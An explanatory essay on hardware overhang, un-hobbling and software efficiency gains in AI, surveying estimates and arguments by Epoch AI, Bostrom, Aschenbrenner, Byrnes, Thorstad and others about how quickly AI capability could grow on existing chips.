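# Hardware overhang, un-hobbling and the speed of software gains in AI

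## What hardware overhang and un-hobbling mean

A hardware overhang is a stock of existing computing power that better AI software could suddenly put to much greater use. Un-hobbling means removing simple limits that keep a trained AI model from using abilities it already has. Both ideas concern how much more capable AI could become, and how soon, if nobody made another chip.

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips, and that the five best-supplied developers of leading models probably used less than half of the working total. Adding to that stock takes factories, buildings and electricity, while better software only has to be copied, though some improvements take effect only after a new training run, which can last months. A software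 change that doubled what the existing chips can do would have the same effect as doubling the number of chips. People disagree about how many such doublings remain and how quickly anyone could find them.

### How a model is trained and run

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, it predicts the next token of a passage, compares the prediction with the real token, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. They usually then add post-training, which is further training on human ratings or on problems with checkable answers. After that the weights stay fixed, and anyone who has a copy can run the model.

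Running a trained model has two stages, which Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) describes in detail. In the prefill stage, the chips process the whole input at once. In the decode stage, they produce the answer one token at a time, and at every step they must read the weights from memory again. Many models use only some of their weights for any one token. Each of these active weights requires one multiplication and one addition per token, and relating the token to the earlier text requires some further computation.

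Each such multiplication or addition is one FLOP, short for floating-point operation, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives chip speeds in FLOP per second. The totals are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Two orders of magnitude are a factor of one hundred, and half an order is roughly a factor of three. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP to train. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 (2025) took about 5 × 10^26, or about five orders of magnitude more.

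Training compute is the work spent on making a model, and inference compute is the work spent on running it. Training takes about three times as much compute per token, because correcting the weights takes about twice the arithmetic of making the prediction. The bigger difference is that a developer trains a model once but runs it every time someone uses it. A model with 100 billion active weights needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP to produce each token, so the arithmetic in a training run of 10^26 FLOP would be enough to produce 500 trillion tokens of output. A company's totals for training and inference can still be similar. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training and half to serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

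FLOP are an imperfect measure of what a stock of chips can run, because the decode stage tends to be limited more by memory than by arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

### Efficiency gains and effective compute

On a graph of capability against training compute, where each step along the horizontal axis is a factor of ten, the line for one fixed set of methods rises. When the methods improve, the line moves to the left, because the same capability takes less compute. Anson Ho of Epoch AI defines software progress as this shift in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). The efficiency gain is the factor by which the required compute falls. Developers also call it a compute multiplier, a term that the blog post *Compute Multipliers*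 (2023) takes from interviews with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Effective compute is the actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gain.

Suppose a laboratory has the chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP and finds methods three times as efficient as its old ones. Its effective compute is then 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It can train a model as capable as one the old methods could have produced only with three times the chips, or with the same chips running for three times as long. It could instead rebuild its old model with about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP and use the remaining two thirds of its chip time for something else. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) call the gain in capability the performance effect and the reduction in required compute the access effect, since it lets poorer developers reach a given level of capability.

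A single discovery can realistically produce a threefold gain. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) estimates in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, that correcting this imbalance produced a gain of threefold or more.

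A threefold gain would add about seven points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one scale. This estimate is based on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which finds that a model's score rises about 6.5 points whenever training compute grows by a factor of 2.7. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025, so a threefold gain would cover a little under half of that difference.

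All this arithmetic assumes that the new line runs parallel to the old one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model capability as a straight line in the logarithm of compute:

C = k · log F + b

Here F is training compute, k is the slope of the line and b is its height. If better software raises b by Δb, the efficiency gain is e^(Δb/k), whatever the model's size. If it raises k instead, the gain grows with the size of the run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence of such a scale-dependent gain in the field's move to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

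A long record of efficiency gains could end if the amount of hardware stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case, meant as an illustration rather than an estimate, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. As long as A is below T, better algorithms raise capability in proportion. Once A passes T, they add nothing until training compute increases.

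Distillation, the training of a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is another complication. It can greatly reduce the compute needed for an existing capability. But Ho points out that if the largest model so far took 10^25 FLOP to train, distillation does not let a developer spend another 10^25 FLOP and get something better.

### Three uses of "overhang"

The word "overhang" has no settled meaning. The forum post *Taboo "compute overhang"* describes asking friends to define the term and getting different answers, and it advises people to drop the term or explain it each time. Three uses are common.

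AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) uses the term in one sense, to mean that enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone writes the software. There would then be many copies of the first such system almost at once. If the software instead arrives while the hardware is still expensive, powerful AI stays rare for a while.

Nvidia's two newest chip types made up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculated that if all of these chips ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, they could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second, depending mostly on how much text each request contained. At 35 tokens per second for each user, that is 14 million to 570 million conversations at once, which gives some idea of how many copies of a model could run. However, these chips are already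 in use, and Epoch AI expects demand for tokens to outgrow supply, so the copies would have to displace other work.

LessWrong, a discussion site with its own reference pages, uses "computing overhang" differently, for the case in which older algorithms wasted much of the available hardware and better ones get far more out of the same machines. This idea is central to an argument that goes back to 2010. *Taboo "compute overhang"* objects to one version of it, the claim that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. Arbitrarily good methods would need very little hardware, so the claim means little until someone says which methods. A commenter replies that the useful version is narrower, namely that developers may be only one or a few easily found insights away from human-level AI at a much lower cost than that of today's largest runs. The commenter concedes that this version is also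 fuzzy, since nobody knows how long an insight will take.

The third use concerns how far laboratories could enlarge their biggest training runs at short notice, for instance when a restriction ended. OpenAI did something like this between 2019 and 2020, when it went from about 4 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2 to about 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3. Aschenbrenner explains the jump as a move from a smaller experiment to an entire data centre. Laboratories may still have room to do this. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and experiments used the rest. In theory, the company could have made its largest run several times bigger without new chips by diverting compute from experiments.

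Untapped efficiency is relevant to how large the reserve in existing hardware is, how fast software has drawn on it, where the gains came from, how much un-hobbling adds and whether AI can find further gains itself. The ability to run many copies affects how quickly and cheaply a gain reaches users. The idea that software progress could feed on itself depends on both, because more efficient software would let a laboratory run more copies of an AI researcher on the same machines. The debate over pausing AI development is mainly about quick scale-up.

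### Un-hobbling

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, introduced the term "un-hobbling" for fixing "obvious ways in which models are hobbled by default". His main example is solving hard mathematics problems. A person who had to answer with the first thing that came to mind would usually fail, and until about 2022 people used language models that way. Prompting a model to write out its steps, known as chain of thought, produced much better answers without changing its weights. His list also includes training on human ratings, tools such as a web browser, longer inputs, and scaffolds, which are programs around a model that plan steps, call tools and feed the results back to it. He distinguishes these from "within-paradigm" improvements, which produce a better base model and so act as efficiency gains.

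He also saw a "test-time compute overhang", meaning that existing chips could produce far more reasoning than models could use coherently. He estimated that GPT-4 could use only hundreds of tokens this way, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought at 100 tokens a minute, whereas millions of tokens would be equivalent to months. Later in 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, trained to think at length before answering.

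The line between un-hobbling and ordinary efficiency gains is not sharp, even in Aschenbrenner's own account. He lists longer inputs under un-hobbling but also calls them "effectively a large compute efficiency gain", because a small model with the right documents in its input can beat a much larger one without them. Reasoning is even harder to classify. In a discussion under the forum post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year*, one participant objected to counting reasoning-trained models as evidence of algorithmic progress. The reply was that better methods do count as progress, but that these models may be using more inference compute in place of training compute, which would make the comparison with older models unfair.

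Compute used when a model runs can substitute for training compute in at least one setting. Aschenbrenner cites a 2021 study of the board game Hex in which about 16 times more compute during play made up for ten times less in training. A model that writes a hundred times as many tokens before it answers uses roughly a hundred times as much compute per answer. Each copy becomes more capable, but a fixed stock of chips can run fewer copies.

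### Four kinds of software change

Software changes also differ in how soon they get more out of existing hardware. New training methods, such as a different architecture or a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, help only after a new training run. The same is true of most data improvements, such as filtering out poor text, writing synthetic text for the skills developers want, or distilling from a larger model.

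Post-training and scaffolds start from a model that already exists. Post-training requires another training run, but it often uses a fraction of the original compute. A scaffold requires no training, so a user can add one the day a model is released. Most of what Aschenbrenner calls un-hobbling is post-training or scaffolding.

The remaining kind is faster code on the same chips. It performs the same number of FLOP in less time, so a measure of progress that counts only FLOP misses it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post that sorts such advances, classes it as work that always has a ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues give the simplest case, in which the low-level routines that do the arithmetic already run at 50% of a chip's capacity, so perfecting them can at most double the speed. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5 and found that the chips reached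 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, though the memory figure includes time lost passing data between chips. Perfect code would therefore speed up the arithmetic by about half and the memory traffic a little more than threefold.

Speculative decoding is one way around the memory limit. A small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass, so the chips read the large model's weights from memory less often. Epoch AI estimates that the same chips produce 1.6 to 2 times as much total output this way.

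## The case that existing hardware holds a large unused reserve

The oldest argument for a large hardware overhang is that computers may become powerful enough for human-level AI long before anyone knows how to program it. Later arguments are based on the gap between the compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it, on past efficiency gains, and on how much the human brain does with modest resources.

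### If software is the slow part

Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) starts from a forecast by several AI researchers that cheap hardware would exceed the processing power of the human brain within a few decades, and that software with human-level abilities would follow within about two more. Human-level AI would therefore probably arrive before 2060. Critics usually disputed the software prediction, because people can have a fast computer without knowing how to program it.

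Sandberg's own summary of the argument, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), concedes much to the critics. ("Singularity" here means a period in which AI rapidly becomes far more capable than people.) Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, yet machine intelligence had not improved to match. One explanation is that progress depends on rare insights and on experiments that must be done in sequence. In that case, 10,000 people probably cannot do in one year what 1,000 people could do in ten years.

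Shulman and Sandberg then ask what each view implies about what happens when human-level AI arrives. If hardware is holding AI back, researchers will build the first human-level AI as soon as the largest machine they can afford is just big enough to run it. They will have little computing power left for more copies, so further growth will have to wait for more hardware. If software is holding AI back, hardware will keep improving past the necessary level while researchers look for the missing ideas. Once they find those ideas, they can immediately run many copies of the AI, or run one copy very fast.

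The surplus grows the longer the software takes to arrive. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, it doubles ten times in 15 years, so the money that would run one copy at the start would run about a thousand at the end. People who are pessimistic about software should therefore expect powerful AI to arrive late and suddenly, while optimists should expect it to arrive early and gradually. Sandberg found it hard to see a coherent case for a late, gradual arrival. He also considered a sudden arrival more dangerous, because a long run of disappointing results would leave most societies unprepared.

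Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) describe the same possibility more dramatically in *Why We Need Friendly AI*. If the algorithms for general intelligence prove "fiendishly difficult" while chips keep getting cheaper, AI copies could soon outnumber people once the algorithms are found, and might run thousands or millions of times faster than human minds.

So far, events have looked more like the hardware-limited case. Language models improve when developers train them with more compute, and developers have bought compute as fast as they could. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, compared with the 1.6-fold a year that a doubling every 18 months would give. There is no large stock of idle chips. The kind of surplus Shulman and Sandberg had in mind could still exist, but only if today's methods are much worse than one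 nobody has thought of yet.

### Bostrom's three overhangs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known treatment. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, writes the speed at which an AI system improves as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into improving an AI system, whether by people or by the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. An overhang is a reason to expect low recalcitrance just when AI reaches human level, because large improvements are then ready to use.

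Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of overhang. With a hardware overhang, the owners of a newly proven system could buy more computers, which might increase its computing power by several orders of magnitude. Customized chips might add one or two more. A content overhang consists of existing books and web pages that the system has not yet absorbed. Bostrom imagines a program that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at machine speed, and so masters the Library of Congress within a few weeks. He considers an algorithm overhang, consisting of improvements that people had designed in advance, possible but less likely.

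Bostrom's figure for buying computers depends on the project starting small. A program that runs on one PC could get thousands of times more computing power for a million dollars, but a program that already needs a supercomputer would cost far more to expand. Bostrom concedes that the first human-level AI might come from a large project with expensive supercomputers, and the leading laboratories now fit that description. Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100 chips and cost about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had about thirty times New Carlisle's computing power, so a company that already had New Carlisle and acquired every other AI chip in the world would gain about one and a half orders of magnitude.

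In *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of this chapter, one participant raised a more general objection by asking why an AI that could read extremely fast would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level. Similarly, if hardware is cheap and helpful, developers will have used plenty of it by then. Another participant suggested that systems below some threshold might be unable to use these resources, but admitted that the threshold would then need explaining.

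The objection has held up well on content. Developers have trained models on internet text without waiting for human-level AI. *Situational Awareness* reports that Meta's Llama 3 trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, against about 30 trillion in a large web collection after deduplication, and it treats a shortage of text as a serious threat to further progress.

### How many copies a training cluster could run

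A hardware overhang can exist even if training the first very capable AI takes every chip its developer owns. Shulman and Sandberg's hardware-limited case assumes an AI that needs an enormous machine to run. A language model needs one mainly for training, so once training ends, the same chips can run copies of the model.

The number of copies follows from a short formula:

copies = C / (T × 2N × s)

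C is the training compute in FLOP, T is the length of the training run in seconds, N is the number of active weights, and s is the number of tokens each copy produces per second. C divided by T is the cluster's speed during training. Each token takes about 2N FLOP to produce.

To finish a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimated size of Grok 4's, in 100 days (8.6 million seconds), a cluster must average 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP per second. If the model has a trillion active weights and the chips do arithmetic as efficiently when running it as when training it, the same cluster could produce 29 million tokens per second. That is enough for about 830,000 copies, each writing 35 tokens per second.

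The number is so large because training covers so much text. On these assumptions, the model processed 83 trillion tokens in 100 days, using three times as much compute per token as running it takes. A single copy writing continuously for that time would produce only 300 million tokens.

In practice, the copies also have to process input. Epoch AI modelled one case with 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output. That ratio raises the computation per output token about ninefold and leaves room for about 92,000 copies. In Epoch AI's model, the same chips produce 40 times less output when each request contains 128,000 tokens of input. A smaller model, with 100 billion active weights, would allow ten times as many copies.

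The amount of work 92,000 copies could do depends on how much human thought a token represents. Aschenbrenner equates 100 tokens with a minute of human thought. By that measure, a copy writing 35 tokens per second thinks 21 times as fast as a person. It can also work 168 hours a week instead of 40, so it does the work of about 88 people, and the whole cluster does the work of about 8 million. This assumes that the model's thinking is as good per token as a person's. If the model needed a hundred times as many tokens to make the same progress, the cluster would still match a research staff of 80,000.

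Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies this reasoning to AI research, arguing that soon after AI can automate the field, developers will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today. Whether those automated researchers could then keep improving their own software is a separate question. A developer that fills its cluster with them also cannot use it to train the next model.

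This is probably the strongest argument for an overhang. It requires no new discovery, and its conclusion holds even if the assumptions are far off. But it gives no reason to think the first very capable AI is near.

### Why a software gain could spread faster than chips

A developer that tripled the efficiency of its software at New Carlisle would get the equivalent of two more data centres of the same size. Based on Epoch AI's figures for New Carlisle, building those two would cost about $70 billion and require 2.2 gigawatts of power capacity. Bostrom estimates that chips from new factories would normally take several years. Once somebody has found the software improvement, it requires no new buildings, power capacity or chips. Forethought expects progress through software alone to be especially rapid because physical manufacturing does not limit it.

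Hardware has also grown quickly lately, though. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year. Tripling is roughly half an order of magnitude, which is also Aschenbrenner's estimate of the yearly gain from better algorithms, so software is not clearly improving faster than hardware on average.

Software improvements can cause a sudden jump in what existing hardware can do. A better training method gets more out of every chip in the next run, including those the developer bought years earlier, whereas each new batch of chips adds only its own capacity.

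A large gain from a new method would at first apply only to the chips controlled by the company that discovered it, and even there it would take time to reach users. Leading laboratories used to publish their methods, but Aschenbrenner points out that they have largely stopped. Rivals could not use the reserve in their own chips until they copied the method or found it themselves.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2027

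In 2024, *Situational Awareness* used past gains to forecast future ones. Its evidence for gains of half an order of magnitude a year came mainly from image recognition between 2012 and 2021, where measurements were good, and from Epoch AI's less certain estimate for language models. Aschenbrenner extended the trend over the four years after GPT-4 and forecast a gain of about two orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, with a range of one to three.

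He expected larger clusters to add another two or three orders of magnitude. His best guess for the total was about five orders, or 100,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4. That is similar to the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he put at 4.5 to 6 orders. If GPT-4 took three months to train, a leading laboratory could then train an equally good model in about a minute.

Aschenbrenner expected un-hobbling to add to this. The largest gain would come from unused thinking time, which he called the test-time compute overhang. If models learned to make good use of 10,000 times as many tokens on a problem, and if the exchange rate from the board game Hex also held for language models, the benefit would equal about a 1,000-fold increase in training compute. He thought a fairly small amount of extra training might be enough to teach models to plan and correct their own errors. The result would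 be an agent resembling a remote colleague, and by 2027 models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher.

Aschenbrenner explains why so many improvements should remain to be found by comparing a language model with a student reading a mathematics textbook. The student reads a few pages slowly, thinks about them, discusses them with friends, tries some problems, fails and tries again. A language model in training goes through the same book quickly, spending little time on any one passage. Most of its training compute also goes to poor-quality web text. Developers accepted this because the simple method worked, but a looming shortage of text gave them a reason to look for a better one. Aschenbrenner accepted that discoveries would become harder to make, but expected growing budgets and staffs to make up for it.

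He acknowledged that progress could stall if the new ways of learning from limited data failed, because repeating the same text stops helping after about 16 passes. He also acknowledged that un-hobbling might produce nothing better than very good chatbots.

Only about two of the forecast's five orders of magnitude come from better algorithms. The others require new data centres, so they are not part of the reserve in existing hardware. Longer thinking also leaves fewer chips for running copies, so adding the gains from longer thinking and from more copies counts the reserve twice.

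### A new method that needs little computing power

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, expects a much larger reserve and a more sudden release. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that language models will never become superintelligent, whatever developers add to them. He expects somebody to discover a different learning method instead, one closer to the brain's. With that method, a single gaming graphics card might be enough to run human-level AI at human speed, and even to train it from scratch. Training would take a thousand times less compute than developers were spending on language models in 2022. He guesses that turning a version that looks irrelevant into superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research.

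This is again Shulman and Sandberg's software-limited case, and the surplus hardware is the chips that companies bought for language models. An H100 is much faster than a gaming card, so New Carlisle alone could run at least 700,000 copies. Measurements of progress in language models would not help anyone predict this, because they track a different method.

Byrnes and Aschenbrenner agree that there is a large reserve but disagree about where it is. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes contrasts two views of machine learning. On one, developers soon get close to the best that an approach can do with the available data and hardware. On the other, every approach can be improved by orders of magnitude, but only through a long series of advances that take thousands of person-years to find. Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on something like the second view. Byrnes leans towards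 the first, which makes his own scenario more abrupt, because developers would also quickly bring a new method close to its best form. He adds that the method would not depend on collections of training data, and that cheap training runs would let researchers test ideas much faster than today.

A commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* replies that even a very efficient method would first work in an inefficient form that needed a lot of hardware. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with a much larger cluster would have trained a system that could automate big parts of AI research. The effects would then appear first at the largest companies, giving the rest of the world some warning.

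The disagreement is about how much research lies between a first working version and an efficient one. Byrnes thinks there is very little, but nobody can measure the development of a method that does not exist. He concedes that highly profitable technologies seldom have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. His counterexamples include Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases, but neither involved nearly as much money and talent as AI does now.

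### The brain as evidence of what is possible

The human brain is the best reason to take Byrnes's scenario seriously. Human brains all share roughly one design, and the instructions for it fit in a rather small genome. People with that design invented farming, science and computers, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. Byrnes believes that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is more or less one learning algorithm repeated across 100 million similar units. If so, there is at least one general way of learning that is quite unlike a language model's, and someone could in principle write it as a program.

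Converting this to a number of chips requires expressing the brain's activity in FLOP. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC of that year could run an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. The brain's synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, pass on about 10^14 signals per second. Byrnes treats 10^14 FLOP per second as a very cautious upper limit for the AI, and a top gaming card of the time could perform 8.3 × 10^13. However, his estimate assumes that people or the AI itself had already spent a few years making the algorithm more efficient. It is therefore weak evidence about the first version, which determines how sudden the change would be.

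A commenter under *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objects to the conversion because graphics cards reach their rated speed only when they multiply full tables of numbers. The brain's connections are sparse, so a card imitating them with full tables would spend most of its time multiplying by zero. The commenter estimates the requirement at about 10^17 FLOP per second, a thousand times Byrnes's limit.

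Whether the reserve is huge or modest depends on that factor of a thousand. The training cluster in the earlier example, at 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP per second, could run 580,000 brain equivalents at the lower figure but only 580 at the higher one. The same gap applies to learning. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so by age 30 a person's brain would have performed about 10^23 FLOP on Byrnes's figure and 10^26 on the commenter's. Grok 4's training run used about 5,000 times the first amount and five times the second.

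Byrnes can fairly answer that an AI does not have to imitate each synapse. An algorithm that did the same job in a way that suited graphics cards might need far less than 10^17 FLOP per second, but nobody knows that algorithm, so nobody can say how much less. A count that starts at birth also leaves out the many millions of years of selection that produced the structure a newborn's brain already has. Byrnes answers that the genome is too small to contain much ready-made knowledge, but even a short algorithm can take a very long time to find. He himself says that dozens of theories of what the layers of the cortex do contradict one another, and that decades of work and billions of dollars have not produced a program that learns as the cortex does.

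## The case that hardware, ceilings and people limit the gains

Anyone who uses past software gains to estimate how much more existing chips could do with better software assumes that researchers could have made those gains without buying more chips. Nobody has seen that happen, because software and hardware have always improved together.

### Software and hardware have grown together

In a short forum post, the AI safety researchers Greenblatt and Mallen discuss a software intelligence explosion (which they call a software-only singularity), in which AI speeds up its own software research on a fixed amount of hardware. A commenter objects that AI has progressed because hardware, algorithms and spending all grew together. The commenter argues that algorithms have always improved faster than hardware production, so past trends already include that difference, and sees no reason for algorithms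 to pull further ahead now.

Greenblatt's reply uses rough yearly figures. Laboratories had about four times as much hardware each year, their research staff grew enough to match the existing staff working 1.6 times as fast, and algorithms became three to four times as efficient. These figures fit two explanations. If the extra hardware produced nearly all of the efficiency gain, software progress would slow sharply once laboratories stopped adding chips. If the extra research effort produced it, a modest increase in effort had a large effect, and a huge staff of AI researchers could achieve far more. Greenblatt takes a position in between, guessing that researchers with a tenth of the hardware would work about 2.5 times more slowly. He put the chance that a software intelligence explosion was feasible at roughly 50%, though he later said that part of his calculation was wrong.

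Anson Ho of Epoch AI has a similar doubt, based on the models themselves. V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came out almost six years after GPT-2. If software had become ten times as efficient every year, V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs are not very different. Ho thinks better data explains much of the gain. Some of it may also depend on scale, so that it grew as training runs grew, even when nobody invented anything new. Researchers cannot resolve this from records of past models, because those records do not show how well a much larger GPT-4 would have worked with the methods of its time.

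Testing ideas also takes hardware. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many software changes look good in small runs but not in large ones. Training on human ratings, or on step-by-step reasoning, would probably have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2.

Ho also notes, as evidence for the other side, that models improved in the year before he wrote even though training compute grew little. This is only a partial test, since laboratories were still buying chips for experiments. He still guesses that software is becoming about ten times as efficient each year, and gives about a 15% chance that automated research could produce five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year.

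Even if software cannot improve quickly by itself, a company with an impressive AI could raise money and buy many more chips. Greenblatt and Mallen count this as a form of hardware overhang, because factories that now make other chips could switch to AI chips. When they wrote, AI took up about 15% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the leading maker of advanced chips. Switching all of that production to AI would therefore increase the supply of AI chips less than sevenfold.

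### Methods may soon reach a ceiling

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes loosely associates the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with the view that developers soon get close to the best an approach can do. In 2018, Christiano imagined giving good graduate students from 1990 a big budget and all the hardware, data and non-AI software of 2017. He thought 20 of them could plausibly get close to the state of the art in three years. If so, 60 person-years of work might replace most of what the field had learned in 27 years, and the students of 1990 mainly lacked hardware and data.

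On this view, a large reserve of untapped gains should be rare, because researchers quickly use up whatever their machines allow. Byrnes gives the example of optimizing code for a particular set of chips. He guesses that engineers might make a hasty first version 20 times faster, but that code they had already optimized for many months would have only about a threefold gain left.

The Chinchilla result is an awkward case for this school, because nobody corrected the balance of model size and training text until 2022. Byrnes suggests that the mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and that researchers found it fairly soon after that. Finding it also required many expensive runs. The defence is reasonable, but it implies that the discovery depended on more hardware, which was Ho's concern.

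Byrnes nevertheless expects a sudden jump, because he makes an exception for new methods that are hard to discover. Suppose today's methods are within a factor of two of their ceiling, and an undiscovered method could eventually be 1,000 times as efficient. If improving the new method took thousands of person-years, it would start out worse than existing AI and overtake it slowly, in full view. If researchers could bring it close to its ceiling within months, it would go from useless to far better than anything else in that time, running on chips that companies already owned.

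According to Byrnes, Christiano does not make this exception. A commenter under the post draws a third conclusion from the same history: software gains will probably run out at a modest level, and further progress will then require much more hardware. The commenter and Byrnes agree about today's methods but disagree about whether a much better one remains to be found. The history of language models is poor evidence on that question, and Byrnes does not consider the analogy strong.

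### Good ideas may become harder to find

Progress could also slow without reaching a ceiling. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish are easy to catch, but the rest are deeper and warier. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

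Replacing human researchers with AI would not make the remaining ideas easier to find. Thorstad accepts that AI would be better at keeping track of a large body of knowledge, but he calls the decline in research productivity "a feature of problems, not agents". Even a slow decline adds up. If each doubling of efficiency took 20% more work than the one before, the tenth would take about five times as much work as the first, and the thirtieth about 200 times as much.

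His target is the idea that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Bostrom's version uses his formula from *Superintelligence*, optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Once an AI does its own research, optimization power rises with its intelligence, I. The outcome then depends on recalcitrance:

- If recalcitrance stays constant, the growth rate is proportional to I, and growth is exponential.
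- If it falls as 1/I, the growth rate is proportional to I², and intelligence would reach infinity in a finite time.
- If it rises in proportion to I, the two effects cancel, and intelligence grows by the same amount each year.

Bostrom supports the second case by supposing that computing systems doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, broadly in line with Moore's law. Thorstad replies that the amount of research needed to keep chips improving at the same rate rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so recalcitrance was rising.

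That answers Bostrom, but the same figures can support an explosion. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over the period, or grew roughly two-million-fold. If AI software followed the same pattern, each doubling of its efficiency would let the same machines run twice as many AI researchers. Their number would rise two-million-fold, while the work needed for each new doubling would rise only 18-fold. The figures for drug research would give a much gloomier forecast. The outcome depends on how fast ideas get harder to find compared with how fast the supply of researchers grows, and Thorstad's examples do not settle that for AI software.

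His argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine tenths of a process can speed up and the rest cannot, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast. Two million AI researchers sharing one set of chips for their experiments might spend most of their time waiting.

Thorstad adds that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. Whether gains look linear depends partly on the scale. Chess and Go use Elo ratings, on which every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Still, he is right that a 33-million-fold increase in transistors per chip did not make computers 33 million times as intelligent.

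Recent evidence from inside an AI company goes against an early slowdown. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR, which evaluates AI systems, was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, but according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check that finding.

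Thorstad could accept all of this. He grants that young fields often progress at a constant or rising rate, but argues that growth at one point on a curve is poor evidence about the rest of it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. To warn about such extrapolations, Thorstad cites a 1960 model of world population that fitted the growth of its time and predicted an infinite population by 2026.

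His argument is also weaker against a hardware overhang than against an endless explosion. He concedes that diminishing returns may be no great obstacle to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Such research could still make existing chips 10 to 100 times as useful. Lambert (2026) takes a similar middle position in *Lossy self-improvement*, arguing that AI coding assistants will help bring a year or more of rapid progress but that self-improvement will not lead to a sudden takeoff.

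### People and organisations may set the pace

A laboratory could find all these gains and still change little outside the laboratory. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society more than its capability will.

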